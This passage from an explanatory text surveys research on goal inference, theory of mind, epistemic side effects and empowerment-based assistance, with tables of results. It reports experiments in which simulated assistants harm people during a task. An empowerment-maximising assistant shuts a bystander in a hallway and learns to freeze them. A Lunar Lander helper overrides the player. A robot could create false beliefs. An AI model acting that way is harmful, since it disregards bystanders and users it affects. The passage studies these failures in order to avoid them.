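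The researchers also used two older experiments. In one, a student chooses between food trucks without being able to see them all. In the other, an astronaut crosses different kinds of ground to pick up packages, and participants judge how hard the astronaut finds each kind of ground to cross and how much the astronaut values each package. The table compares three methods by their correlation with human judgments. The middle column shows the results when the same language model built the formal descriptions and then answered the questions itself, without the inverse planning program. The last column shows the results for o3, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI, which answered directly.

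| Task | LIRAS | Without inverse planning | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks, beliefs | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Food trucks, desires | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Astronaut, value of packages | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Astronaut, cost of terrain | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 |
| Gems, ordinary rules | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Gems, two keys per door | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Gems, reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
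| Gems, keys of another colour | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.79 |
| Gems, two players | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

According to the paper's abstract, LIRAS outperforms the other models in all domains, but o3 has the higher correlation in three of the nine rows. The margins in those rows are small, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. In the gem mazes, LIRAS matched people's judgments about as closely as one half of the participants matched the other half, so it had little room to improve.

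The version in the middle column provides the stronger evidence for inverse planning. It used the same language model and the same kind of formal description, but did much worse on every task. A language model of that size could describe the situation well enough, but couldn't reliably infer from the description what the agent wanted. The comparison with o3 is less informative today because newer language models have replaced o3. A later section covers how well such models infer goals by themselves.

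LIRAS still depends on people for much of its information. The researchers had to list the actions the agent could take and spell out rules that a person would take for granted, such as that nobody can walk through a building. Its formal descriptions can't represent continuous space, and reading a scene square by square only works if the scene is a grid. Ying and colleagues also say it can't yet handle complex interactions between several agents, especially when they compete. In their two-player mazes, the players worked together to get one of them a gem, so neither had a reason to get in the other's way.

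## What the other agent believes

While Tom is out, Ruth moves the salt from the left cupboard to the right one. He can reach both, so by the test for a blocked goal she has not affected him, because a sequence of his own actions still ends with salt in his dinner. But nobody saw her move it, so Tom will open the left cupboard first. Then he may search the rest of the kitchen, which delays him, or decide that the salt has run out and give up.

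Whether any sequence of Tom's actions leads to the goal is therefore a different question from whether he can reach it given what he believes, which depends on the actions he will actually choose, including what he does when he finds that he was wrong. The test for spoiled plans comes closer to capturing this, but it uses policies that give an action for each state, such as "open whichever cupboard holds the salt". That policy still works after Ruth's move, but Tom can't follow it because he can't see through cupboard doors. He can only follow policies that choose actions based on what he has seen.

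### The wrong goal from the same step

Tom's beliefs also affect what Ruth can infer by watching him. Suppose she also moved the sugar from the right cupboard to the left, so the two ingredients have swapped places. Tom comes in and heads for the left cupboard. As at the junction in the previous section, going straight to the correct cupboard for an ingredient has a cost of 4, starting with the other cupboard has a cost of 6, and $\beta=1$.

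If Ruth infers Tom's goal from the kitchen as it really is, the left cupboard is the efficient way to the sugar, so she gives a probability of 0.88 that he wants sugar. If she uses the kitchen as Tom believes it to be, the left cupboard is the efficient way to the salt, so she gives salt the 0.88 probability instead. In the first case, she might save the sugar for him and use up the last of the salt.

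She may not be sure whether he knows about the swap. If she is 90% sure that he doesn't, the probability of salt is 0.80. If she is only 50% sure, she learns nothing from his step, and the probability of salt stays at 0.50.

Several combinations of belief and desire often fit the same behaviour. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of a student who walks to the library on a Sunday and finds it locked. Most likely he wants a book and thinks the library is open. But he may be almost certain it's shut and need the book badly enough to try anyway. Or, if he is carrying a book due back tomorrow, he may know it's shut and have come to use the night drop box, in which case the locked door hasn't frustrated him.

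### The student who turned back

The same researchers ran an experiment on how people sort out such combinations, and Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) analysed it more fully in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. Sixteen participants watched overhead animations of a hungry student on a campus. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes come to the campus, but it has only two parking spots. Buildings block the student's view, and the display showed participants which areas he could see. They rated how much he liked each truck and what he had believed about the hidden parking spot before he set off.

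In one scenario, the Korean truck is in the near spot and the Lebanese truck is in the far one, behind a building. The student's path supports an inference at each stage:

1. From his office he sees the Korean truck. The far spot could hold the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing.
2. He walks past the Korean truck. He must like one of the others better and think it may well be behind the building, or the walk wouldn't be worth it.
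3. He reaches the corner, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. So he prefers Korean food to Lebanese, and the truck he was hoping for must have been the Mexican one.

The participants agreed. They rated Mexican as his favourite, Korean second and Lebanese last, and judged that he had expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot, although it never appears in the scene.

To reproduce this, Baker and colleagues model the student with a **partially observable Markov decision process**. This is a Markov decision process in which the agent can't see the whole state, so it assigns a probability to each possible state and plans on that basis. For a single action $A$, the observer calculates

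$$\Pr(B,D,P,S\mid A)\;\propto\;\Pr(A\mid B_1,D)\,\Pr(B_1\mid P,B_0)\,\Pr(P\mid S)\,\Pr(B_0,D,S)$$

The first factor on the right is the probability, by the Boltzmann rule, that the student would take this action after updating his beliefs. The second covers how his percept $P$, which is what he would see from where he stands, would change his beliefs from $B_0$ to $B_1$; $B$ stands for both. The third covers what that percept would be. The last is the prior for his initial beliefs $B_0$, his desires $D$ and the situation $S$. For a whole path, the observer repeats the belief update at every step.

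The researchers compared this model with three simpler ones. The first assumes that the student knows where every truck is. The second assumes that walking costs him nothing. The third leaves out his mental states and uses cues from his movement, such as which truck he moves towards. The table shows how each model correlated with the average human rating over 73 scenarios.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
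|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

An observer who uses the first of the simpler models gets the student's goal wrong. This observer assumes the student knew that the Mexican truck had stayed away. A student who knew that wouldn't walk to it, so the observer can't count his walk as evidence that he wants Mexican food. The walk looks like a mistake, and the Korean lunch he ends up with looks like what he wanted. If Grace, who could send a food truck home in the earlier example, relied on this observer, she would keep the Korean truck and might cancel the Mexican truck he had crossed the campus to find.

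The movement-cue model matched people's belief ratings about as well as the full model did, so those ratings alone don't show that an observer has to model minds. But the cue model needed ten weights fitted to the ratings, and most of its predictions fell into two clusters with little variation inside them.

A second experiment, with 176 participants, separated the models better. Participants had to work out the locations of three hidden food carts from a customer's path. They knew that he liked cart A best, then B, then C, and that A and B might be closed. In one case he saw the north spot, went on until he could see the west spot, and returned to eat at the north one. Participants concluded that B was in the north and A in the west. Under the rules they had been given, A must also have been closed, or he would have stayed there. The full model's correlation with their judgments was 0.91,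 and none of the simpler models got above 0.63, although the uncertainty around those lower figures is wide.

A planner can also use this kind of inference. If Tom goes out to buy chicken and comes back with eggs, Ruth can guess without going to look that the butcher was shut, and be more careful with whatever chicken is left.

The 2011 analysis of the first experiment gave similar correlations, 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs, but it isn't independent support. Both papers describe 17 recruits, six women and eleven men, with one man excluded, so they almost certainly used the same people. The earlier paper tested one more model, in which the student has beliefs but never changes them when he sees something new. Its correlations were only 0.61 for desires and 0.39 for beliefs, so an observer has to keep track of what the agent sees along the way as well as what it believed at the start.

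In both analyses, the full model fitted participants' judgments about beliefs less well than their judgments about desires. Baker and colleagues suggest this is because no movement shows what someone thinks is in a glass as plainly as reaching for it shows that she wants a drink. Ruth should therefore expect to be less sure of what Tom believes than of what he wants. She also lacks the shading that told participants what the student could see. As with the aliens in the maze, the correlations measure agreement with other observers, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that people may assume others are more rational than they really are.

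### Side effects on knowledge and belief

*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines an **epistemic side effect** as a change to some agent's knowledge or beliefs that the acting agent causes and that its objective did not explicitly include. Ruth caused one when she moved the salt. The paper requires knowledge to be true, so she destroyed Tom's knowledge of where the salt was without changing his belief. He still believes it is on the left, which is now false.

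They describe three ways such effects can do damage. The acting agent may create **false beliefs** by giving wrong information, doing something that others misread, or secretly changing the world. It may create **ignorance**, for example by changing someone's password. It may also create **true beliefs** that lead to harm. Suppose Bob wrongly believes that the mall is closed and that he would be safe there if it were open, when there is actually a pandemic. If his virtual assistant tells him only that the mall is open, he may go and catch the disease.

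To make a robot take account of this, they adapt the reward for considering others, which pays the robot according to how much the final state is worth to the next agent. That value isn't well defined if the next agent can't see everything, because two people in the same kitchen will act differently if they have seen different things. So they replace the value of a state, $V(s')$, with the value of a state together with a history:

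$$\gamma\,\alpha_2\,\mathbb{E}_{V\sim P}\big[V(h,s')\big]$$

Here $h$ is everything the person has observed, and the expectation averages over the robot's guesses about what the person wants and how they will act. The person chooses their next action based on this history, but its outcome depends on the actual state. If the salt is on the right but the person last saw it on the left, the value includes their wasted trip to the left.

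The same change handles the earlier case in which Ruth falsely tells Tom that the shops are shut. Her statement becomes part of $h$, he stays at home, and the value falls even though the shops are open.

Klassen and colleagues tested the new reward in a simulated kitchen. A robot takes utensils from a corner cupboard and dishes from the right-hand one, cooks, and puts everything away. Then a person comes in who hasn't watched the robot and can't see into closed cupboards. Each action by the robot or the person carries a penalty of 1. The table shows how much worse off each kind of robot left the person.

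| What the robot considers | Needs dishes | Needs utensils | Needs dishes, checks one cupboard | Wet floor | Expired food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own task only | −7 | 0 | never finishes | −10 | −8 |
| The person, as if they saw everything | 0 | −1 | 0 | −10 | −8 |
| The person, given what they can see | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot that considers only its own task puts everything in the corner cupboard, which is quickest. A person who wants the dishes then loses seven steps, or never finds them if they are the Tom who gives up after checking one cupboard. The second robot puts everything in the right-hand cupboard, because that would shorten the walk for someone who could see through doors. The person also expects the dishes to be there, so this robot's two zeros for dishes are partly luck. The third robot spends four extra steps putting each thing back where it was.

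In the wet-floor test, the shortest route knocks over a warning sign. The second robot knocks it over too, because it imagines a person who can see the water without a sign (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*). In the last test, the person sees food in an open cupboard, doesn't realize it has expired, eats it and gets sick. The third robot takes one more step and closes the door.

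Closing the door also shows a weakness of the reward. The robot protects the person by keeping them ignorant, and the food is still there for whoever opens the cupboard next. Because the reward depends only on outcomes, it would equally favour a lie that led to a better result. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot directly penalise a false belief. If Tom keeps believing that his sister had the jam, and the belief never harms him, the reward is unaffected. The method also cannot easily represent someone whose goal is to find something out, such as where an object is.

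The optional cap is also looser here. The earlier capped average applied the cap to each guess separately. This one compares the average value over all the robot's guesses with the average at the start, so a gain under one guess can offset a loss under another.

The robot also needs a lot of information in advance. The researchers wrote the person's possible policies by hand and, for the cupboard tests, told the robot that dishes and utensils were equally likely. An earlier version of the paper suggests that the robot could instead sample possible reward functions and simulate what a person with each one would do. But the robot would have to know what the person can observe, and the method assumes that the person can do the same things as the robot, which raises the problem of the tall robot and the high shelf again.

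Other questions remain open. When several people share a house, a belief that helps one person may hurt another. Some false beliefs are socially acceptable, such as a child's belief in the tooth fairy. Many formal models of belief assume that people draw every conclusion that follows from what they believe, but people forget things and contradict themselves.

### Telling someone or changing the world

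The kitchen robot has no explicit model of beliefs. In *Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind*, Shvo, Hari and colleagues (2022) gave Pepper, a humanoid robot, such a model so that it could detect when a person's plan was about to fail.

In their kitchen example, Alice puts a bowl in cabinet 1 and leaves. Bob moves it to cabinet 2 and leaves too. Alice comes back and takes out a can of soup. The robot then works as follows:

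1. It has kept a record of what each person believes. Someone learns of an action only if they were in the room, so Alice still believes that the bowl is in cabinet 1.
2. It infers her goal with a planner, much as in Ramírez and Geffner's method, but plans from her beliefs. She wants soup, and her plan is to get the bowl from cabinet 1.
3. It looks for a plan made of her own actions that would work in the kitchen as it is. She could get the bowl from cabinet 2.
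4. It checks whether it and Alice agree about which of these plans would work. They disagree about both.
5. It looks for the cheapest actions of its own that would end the disagreement. It can tell her where the bowl is, or move the bowl back.

The comparison follows a method by Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, in *Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind*. Write $B_R$ for "the robot believes that" and $B_H$ for "the human believes that". For each plan $\pi$, the robot has to bring about

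$$\big(B_R\,\text{valid}(\pi)\wedge B_R B_H\,\text{valid}(\pi)\big)\;\vee\;\big(B_R\,\neg\text{valid}(\pi)\wedge B_R B_H\,\neg\text{valid}(\pi)\big)$$

where a plan is valid if it would achieve the human's goal. In words, either both of them think that the plan works or both think that it doesn't, as far as the robot can tell.

The technical appendix to *Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind* points out that agreement isn't enough. The robot could tell Alice that the bowl has left cabinet 1 and then hide it somewhere new. Both would then agree that neither plan works, and Alice would have no bowl. The paper therefore also requires at least one plan that both believe works.

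Telling Alice where the bowl is and moving it back both satisfy the condition for her. But Bob correctly believes that the bowl is in cabinet 2. If the robot moves it back while he is away, it repairs Alice's plan but makes Bob's belief false, and the condition doesn't cover him. Telling Alice leaves Bob's belief true. In the kitchen example, the researchers allowed the robot only to talk, so it told her.

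The other two scenarios depend on what people can see. In one, Alice is sitting in the room when Bob walks off with her phone charger, but she has her back to it, so the robot infers that she hasn't noticed and fetches a spare from the bedroom. In the other, Bob is about to tell Alice about Eve's surprise party and doesn't know that Eve is still just outside the open door. The robot could send him a message, but it closes the door instead. Timing matters more here than in the bowl scenario, where Alice can still search for a bowl, because Bob can't take the secret back once Eve has overheard it.

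Zhang and Williams (2023), in *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents’ Beliefs*, consider another option for human-robot teams. When teammates have different beliefs about which plans are feasible, the robot can adapt its own actions as well as communicate.

Shvo and colleagues showed people videos of the three scenarios, with either the full method described here or a control version labelled ToM-Def running the robot. The reported statistics imply two groups of about 40. Participants rated how well the robot recognised, predicted and adapted to what people were thinking, and how helpful it was, with four questions for each. The robot with the full method scored higher on all four scales in all three scenarios ($p<0.001$ for each comparison). In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the full method rated the robot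 as more helpful about 80% of the time for the charger, 86% for the kitchen and 78% for the secret, counting ties as half.

These impressions come from people who watched a video, not from anyone the robot helped. The researchers staged part of the video. Pepper can barely handle objects, so they paused the recording to put the charger in its hand, and closed the door themselves. The acoustics were poor, so they replaced the robot's speech with a distorted recording of their own voice. They supplied Bob's goal of keeping the secret from Eve instead of having the robot infer it from what he said. The reasoning ran in real time, but only because they had simplified the scenes. In two larger test worlds with crates and deliveries, working out what to do about a misunderstanding took up to five minutes, and the time grows quickly with the number of people and each further layer of beliefs about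 beliefs.

They also ran simulations in which the person searches place by place if the first plan fails. In one set, Bob has to bring a medical kit to a drop zone but is wrong about which room the kit is in. A robot that knows the right room can save him the search. In some runs, though, the researchers gave the robot false beliefs too. Bob goes wherever the robot tells him, so it can send him to the wrong room and make his search longer.

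## Choosing a plan when the other's goal is uncertain

Tom is back at the junction in the corridor, on his way to A or B, and Ruth is moving a sofa through the same building. She can take a shortcut that saves her 3 steps, but the sofa will then block the way to B. If Tom wants B, he loses the equivalent of 10 steps. If he wants A, he loses nothing.

### Expected frustration

Ruth doesn't know which he wants, so she weighs each possible loss by its probability. The result is the **expected frustration** of her plan $\pi$:

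$$\text{EF}(\pi)=\sum_{g}P(g\mid a_1,\dots,a_t)\,L(\pi,g)$$

Goal inference gives the probability of each goal $g$, and $L(\pi,g)$ is Tom's loss from the plan if $g$ is his goal, measured against Ruth's chosen baseline. She adds this sum to her own costs and picks the plan with the lowest total. If she cares more or less about Tom than about herself, she can first multiply the sum by a caring coefficient, which is 1 here.

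Before Tom moves, A and B are equally likely to be his goal, so the shortcut has an expected frustration of $0.5\times 10=5$. That is more than the 3 steps it saves, so Ruth takes the detour. If she first sees him step right, the probability of B drops to 0.12 and the expected frustration to 1.2, so she takes the shortcut. Her choice changes when the probability of B is 0.3, because $0.3\times 10=3$. If losing B would give Tom a frustration of 30, her choice would change at 0.1, and seeing one step right would not be enough for her to take the shortcut.

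Her prior matters too. If she starts out 90% sure that Tom wants B, she sticks to the detour until his second step right.

Under a worst-case rule, Ruth would refuse the shortcut both before and after Tom's step, because B could still be his goal and he would then lose 10. She would refuse it even after he had taken a hundred steps to the right. Acting on her best guess would instead make her too quick to take the shortcut. She would take it as soon as B became the less likely goal, so if B had a probability of 0.49, she would impose an expected loss of 4.9 on Tom to save herself 3 steps.

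Expected frustration avoids both faults but still allows some harm. If Ruth takes the shortcut every time Tom steps right, he will lose B about one time in eight.

The formula also gives one way to set the weights in Klassen and colleagues' score for blocked goals. If each goal's weight is its probability times the loss from blocking it, the score equals the expected frustration from blocked goals.

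Sometimes a planner can find an action that suits several goals. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals a person may have. In one of the paper's gem mazes, a player asks the assistant to unlock a red door, but there are two. The assistant can't tell whether the player wants the blue gem or the green one, so it unlocks the door that leads to both.

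### Waiting for one more step

Ruth could also put the sofa down and watch Tom take a step before she decides. If she decides now, she takes the detour, at a cost of 3. If she waits, he is equally likely to go either way:

- If he steps right, she takes the shortcut, with an expected frustration of 1.2.
- If he steps left, she takes the detour, which costs her 3.

The average is $0.5\times 1.2+0.5\times 3=2.1$, or 0.9 less than deciding now. Waiting therefore pays if it costs her less than about 0.9 steps.

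Watching a second step is worth less than watching the first. If Tom's first step was to the right, a second observation lowers the expected cost by about 0.4, from 1.2 to about 0.8. If his first step was to the left, a second observation is worth nothing, because an observation helps Ruth only if it could change her choice, and she will take the detour whichever way Tom goes next.

### When the probability is wrong

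These numbers assume that $\beta=1$, where $\beta$ sets how reliably Tom picks the better route. If he picks it less reliably, with $\beta=0.25$, then B still has a probability of 0.38 after a step right, and the shortcut has an expected frustration of 3.8. Ruth still assumes $\beta=1$ and calculates 1.2, so she takes the shortcut when she should take the detour.

If she knew where Tom was going, she could estimate $\beta$ by counting how often he took the better route. But she has to infer his goal and his reliability from the same steps. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer can't separate the two from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents their wants, and a decision procedure $p$, which turns those wants into a policy. A pair explains the person's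 policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. Any reward function can be part of such a pair, because $p$ could ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$.

This remains true even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. If Ruth knew that Tom always acted optimally, she could learn more about what he wants by watching him in other buildings. Without that assumption, she can explain whatever he does there by changing $p$ instead of $R$.

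She might try choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. They argue that three empty explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

1. Tom wants nothing and just behaves as he does.
2. Tom gets a reward for doing exactly what he does, whatever that is, and always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
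3. Tom gets a penalty for doing exactly what he does, and always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any of these would make Ruth's calculation useless. The first makes every state worth 0 to Tom, the second gives him the same reward at every step wherever he is, and the third gives him the same penalty at every step. His value function is flat in each case, so no plan can lower it. Ruth could let his chicken spoil and close off both A and B, and she would still calculate that he had lost nothing.

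The reverse of the correct explanation also fits the behavior. Suppose Tom wants A and usually takes the easier route, so he steps right 88% of the time. A man who wants B and usually takes the harder route would do the same. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original, so a preference for simplicity can't rule it out. If Ruth believed it, she would respond to Tom's step right by protecting B.

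Their argument about simplicity is less secure than the proof that any reward fits. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and they give mostly informal arguments that a sensible account of human behaviour is much longer than the empty ones. In practice, observers also start with assumptions. For example, using the Boltzmann rule with a positive $\beta$ already rules out the man who prefers the more expensive route.

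But such assumptions can't come from the behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions, and reason that people must share some of them, since people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. Which assumptions a planner uses can affect whom it frustrates. In the maze where an agent used its only key on the wrong door, the agent's goal appeared to be the yellow gem under the Boltzmann rule, but the red one under the model of a short-sighted agent.

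### A goal that isn't on the list

Suppose Tom wants to reach a third place, C, that Ruth hasn't thought of. The way to C also starts to the right and has the same costs as the way to A, but the sofa would block it. Tom takes two steps right. Ruth's list contains only A and B, so she gives B a probability of 0.02 and the shortcut an expected frustration of 0.2. She is almost certain that the shortcut will frustrate no one, so she takes it, and Tom loses 10.

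If C had been on her list from the start, with the same prior as the others, the two steps would have left A and C equally likely, at just under 0.5 each. The expected frustration would have been 5, and she would have taken the detour. Watching longer doesn't correct the mistake, because each step towards C also looks like a step towards A. After a third step right, she puts the expected frustration at only 0.02.

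Ruth could reserve some probability for "something else". Suppose she starts with 10% on an unknown goal, and assumes that Tom would be equally likely to step right or left if he had that goal and that the sofa would block it. After two steps right, the expected frustration is 0.8, still well below 3. The reserve helps little here because A explains Tom's steps very well. It would help more if he were doing something that neither A nor B explained, such as walking back and forth.

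### Keeping options open

A planner can do without the list by protecting Tom's ability to do things in general. The usual measure of this is **empowerment**, or how much influence an agent's actions have over its future states. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, use this definition:

$$\mathcal E(s)=\max_{p(\vec A_T\mid s)} I(\vec A_T;S_T\mid s)$$

Here $\vec A_T$ is a sequence of $T$ actions and $S_T$ is the state after them. Their mutual information, $I$, measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the state. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

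If the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach in $T$ steps. If Tom can reach eight, his empowerment is $\log_2 8=3$ bits, and if Ruth's plan leaves him only four, it falls to 2 bits. Differences that arise by chance don't increase empowerment. For example, a faulty hob that lights at random makes more futures possible, but Tom can't influence which of them happens.

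Du and colleagues add the person's empowerment, multiplied by a coefficient, to an assistant's usual reward. They tested this method in a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person in a corner or in the centre. The assistant can move the blocks but can't see the person's goal. The table shows how often the person reached the goal in 100 trials with each kind of assistant.

| What the assistant does | Person in a corner | Person in the centre |
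|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 100% |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% | 55% |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 90% | 50% |
| Raises the person's empowerment | 100% | 100% |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the person's true goal. The block kept the person from reaching the goal, so they stopped next to it and waited. Waiting gave the assistant no new evidence that might have corrected its inference, so the assistant left the block there.

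Making every square a candidate didn't solve the problem, because the assistant could stay unsure for too long. But when the short list contained the goal, inference was more efficient. From the centre, the person needed 2.6 steps on average, compared with 4.8 when the assistant raised empowerment.

Du and colleagues also tested the idea with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. A program helped with the controls but didn't have the location of the landing site. Empowerment takes too long to calculate exactly in this game, so they simulated random actions and used the spread of the craft's final positions instead. Players landed successfully 33% of the time when this measure was part of the helper's reward, compared with 17% when it wasn't. Players also said the helper made parts of the task easier. They rated their own control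 higher too, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions.

With too high a coefficient, the helper tended to override the player and hover, since a craft can go almost anywhere until it lands. More generally, achieving a goal often uses up other options. When Tom eats his chicken, he can no longer do anything else with it, so an assistant that cared only about empowerment might prefer him to leave it in the fridge.

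Preserving empowerment also protects options that nobody wants. Six light switches have 64 possible settings, so control over them can be worth 6 bits. Control over whether the chicken is fresh or spoiled adds at most one bit. If Ruth had to either tape over the switches or let the chicken spoil, she would preserve more empowerment by letting the chicken spoil, even though Tom wants his dinner and never touches most of the switches.

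At the junction, the sofa reduces Tom's possible destinations from two to one, whether or not he has stepped right. A planner that considers only empowerment therefore ignores his step, and may protect his access to B long after it is clear that he wants A. But it would also protect his access to C, as long as its description of the building included C as a place he could go. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. In their grid, an assistant that switched to raising empowerment once the person was stuck would have moved the block off the goal.

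### Whose options?

In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) added a second person to such grids. The assistant tries to increase the influence or choices of one person, the user, while the other, the bystander, acts independently. Both people are rewarded for reaching their goals, and they can share a goal square, so one can succeed without the other failing.

In one grid, the user starts trapped in a corner. The assistant frees them by pushing a box aside, but the box blocks a narrow hallway and shuts the bystander in. The assistant could have helped the user just as much by moving out of the way. It then leaves the box there because its reward doesn't depend on the bystander. The same thing happened with all four measures of influence or choice that Yang and colleagues tried.

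An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less than one that could do both, but it reduced the bystander's empowerment by about as much. In another grid, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps at a time. It learned to do this more often as training went on, although its only reward was the user's empowerment. The user and the bystander can't walk through each other, which may be why freezing the bystander gave the user more freedom.

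Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of the hallway grid by moving the key and the goal. The assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and kept the assistant from pushing the box into place. These results are weaker evidence than 106 different layouts would be, because the walls, boxes and starting positions stayed the same. The assistant also never sees anyone's goal, so moving the goal gives it little reason to act differently. Yang and colleagues designed the layout by hand, and say that this kind of disempowerment requires a bottleneck.

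They then tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 problem layouts and had no significant effect on it in the rest, but the user received significantly less reward than before. A cap on the bystander's share, like the one in the capped average, would remove the assistant's reason to help the bystander at the user's expense. The assistant would still need to know what each bystander can do, which Yang and colleagues consider unrealistic when there are many.

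### Acting to find out

Ruth can also act to learn Tom's goal, which researchers call active goal recognition. Amato and Baisero (2019), in *Active Goal Recognition*, point out that most methods assume an observer who can watch all the time without effort or interruption. A real observer may have to move a camera or take time away from another task, so Amato and Baisero combine goal recognition with the observer's other work. Ruth, for example, has to choose whether to put down the sofa and watch.

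Shvo and McIlraith (2020), in another paper titled *Active Goal Recognition*, describe how an observer can plan its own tests. To run a test, the observer sets up the required conditions and then senses something. In their example, police are looking for a terrorist who may leave the city by plane, train or bus, and can block only one route. They fly a drone to the zoo and see him there. The zoo is on the best route to the airport but not on the best route to either station, so they conclude that he is heading for the airport.

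The conclusion depends on the assumption that Tom takes the best route. Shvo and McIlraith's method drops a goal if none of the optimal plans for it fits the observations. If Ruth used this rule, she would rule out B as soon as Tom stepped right, even if he had only moved to let someone pass. With a probability of zero, B would add nothing to expected frustration, so she would feel free to block it. Shvo and McIlraith accept that such assumptions can be too strong and note that an observer can use probabilities instead.

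An observer that can act could also make its own guess about someone's goal come true. Shvo and McIlraith want the observer's plan to be non-intervening, meaning that it finds out the person's goal without disturbing their pursuit of it. For example, the police shouldn't become certain of a terrorist's destination by flying him to the airport in a helicopter. Ruth should likewise choose a test that leaves Tom's plan working and no harder to carry out, whichever goal he has. She can look at the label on the parcel he is carrying, but she shouldn't put a chair in the right-hand corridor to see whether he climbs over it.

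It matters whom a test delays and whom it helps. Suppose a test would delay Tom by half a step and reveal his goal for certain. Before he has moved, Ruth would otherwise take the detour, which doesn't delay him. The test would save her 1.5 steps on average but only slow him down. After he has stepped right, she would otherwise take the shortcut, with an expected loss to him of 1.2 steps, so the test would then be worth the half-step delay to him as well.

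### Asking

The simplest test is to ask Tom where he is going. If he answers truthfully, Ruth takes the shortcut when he says A and the detour when he says B. At even odds, her average loss is then 1.5, so asking is worth up to 1.5 steps, compared with 0.9 for watching him take one step.

His words can also help when he says something less direct. If $u$ is what he says, Ruth adds one more factor to the calculation:

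$$P(g\mid a_1,\dots,a_t,u)\;\propto\;P(g)\,P(a_1,\dots,a_t\mid g)\,P(u\mid g)$$

This version treats his words and his steps as separate evidence about the goal. Suppose he steps right but makes a remark he is four times as likely to make if he wants B. The probability that he wants B then rises from 0.12 to 0.35. The expected frustration of the shortcut is now 3.5, so Ruth goes back to the detour.

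*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to estimate how likely a remark is under each possible goal. The method works out a plan for each goal and picks the actions in it that a person would want help with. A language model then estimates how likely someone is to ask for those actions in the words of the remark. The researchers showed 120 people short animations of a player and a robot in a gem maze, and half of the people also saw the player's instruction to the robot. Those who saw the instruction identified the goal sooner and with less doubt. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.96 with people's ratings.

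The assistant in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' 2024 paper uses the same idea to decide how to help. If a person puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", it works out that they want three of each. The assistant updates its probabilities only on what the person says and does, not on its own behaviour. In the model, the person has a joint plan for both of them, so if the assistant treated its own behaviour as evidence, it might conclude from having stood still that the person wanted something that required no help.

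The researchers tested it on 30 gem mazes and 25 household tasks. The table shows the average probability the assistant gave to the true goal, followed by the length of the resulting plan compared with the full method's.

| What the assistant considers | Gem mazes | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 0.31, 1.68 times as long | 0.25, 1.30 times as long |
| Instructions only | 0.55, 1.26 times as long | 0.37, 1.33 times as long |
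| Both | 0.74 | 0.63 |

Guessing among the four gems would give 0.25, and the actions alone did little better. The results show that the two kinds of evidence can complement each other, but not how informative either is in everyday life, because the researchers deliberately varied how much a person's actions and words revealed.

This assistant can interpret instructions but can't ask questions. It estimates each action's cost by assuming it will know the person's goal from the next step on. At the junction, such a planner would estimate that waiting one step saves 1.5, when it actually saves 0.9. If waiting had a cost of 1.2, the planner would wait when it should take the detour. It would also assign no value to asking a question, because it assumes it will learn the goal anyway. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest having the assistant plan for how its own beliefs will change, so that it can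 tell when a question is worth asking.

Asking can also reveal a goal that Ruth hasn't thought of. If she asks Tom where he is going and he says C, she can add C to her list. Watching him would never have told her this, because his steps fitted A equally well. But C stays off the list if she asks "A or B?" instead of an open question, or if she only uses his answer to choose between the goals she already has.

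These experiments also assume that the person is speaking to the assistant and wants its help. The bystander in Yang and colleagues' hallway has no reason to tell the assistant anything until the box has shut them in. Tom may not know that Ruth is coming with a sofa, so he won't think to mention where he is going. A planner that relies on instructions will hear from its user, but it has to seek out and ask the other people its plan might frustrate.

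## Helping and hindering as intentions

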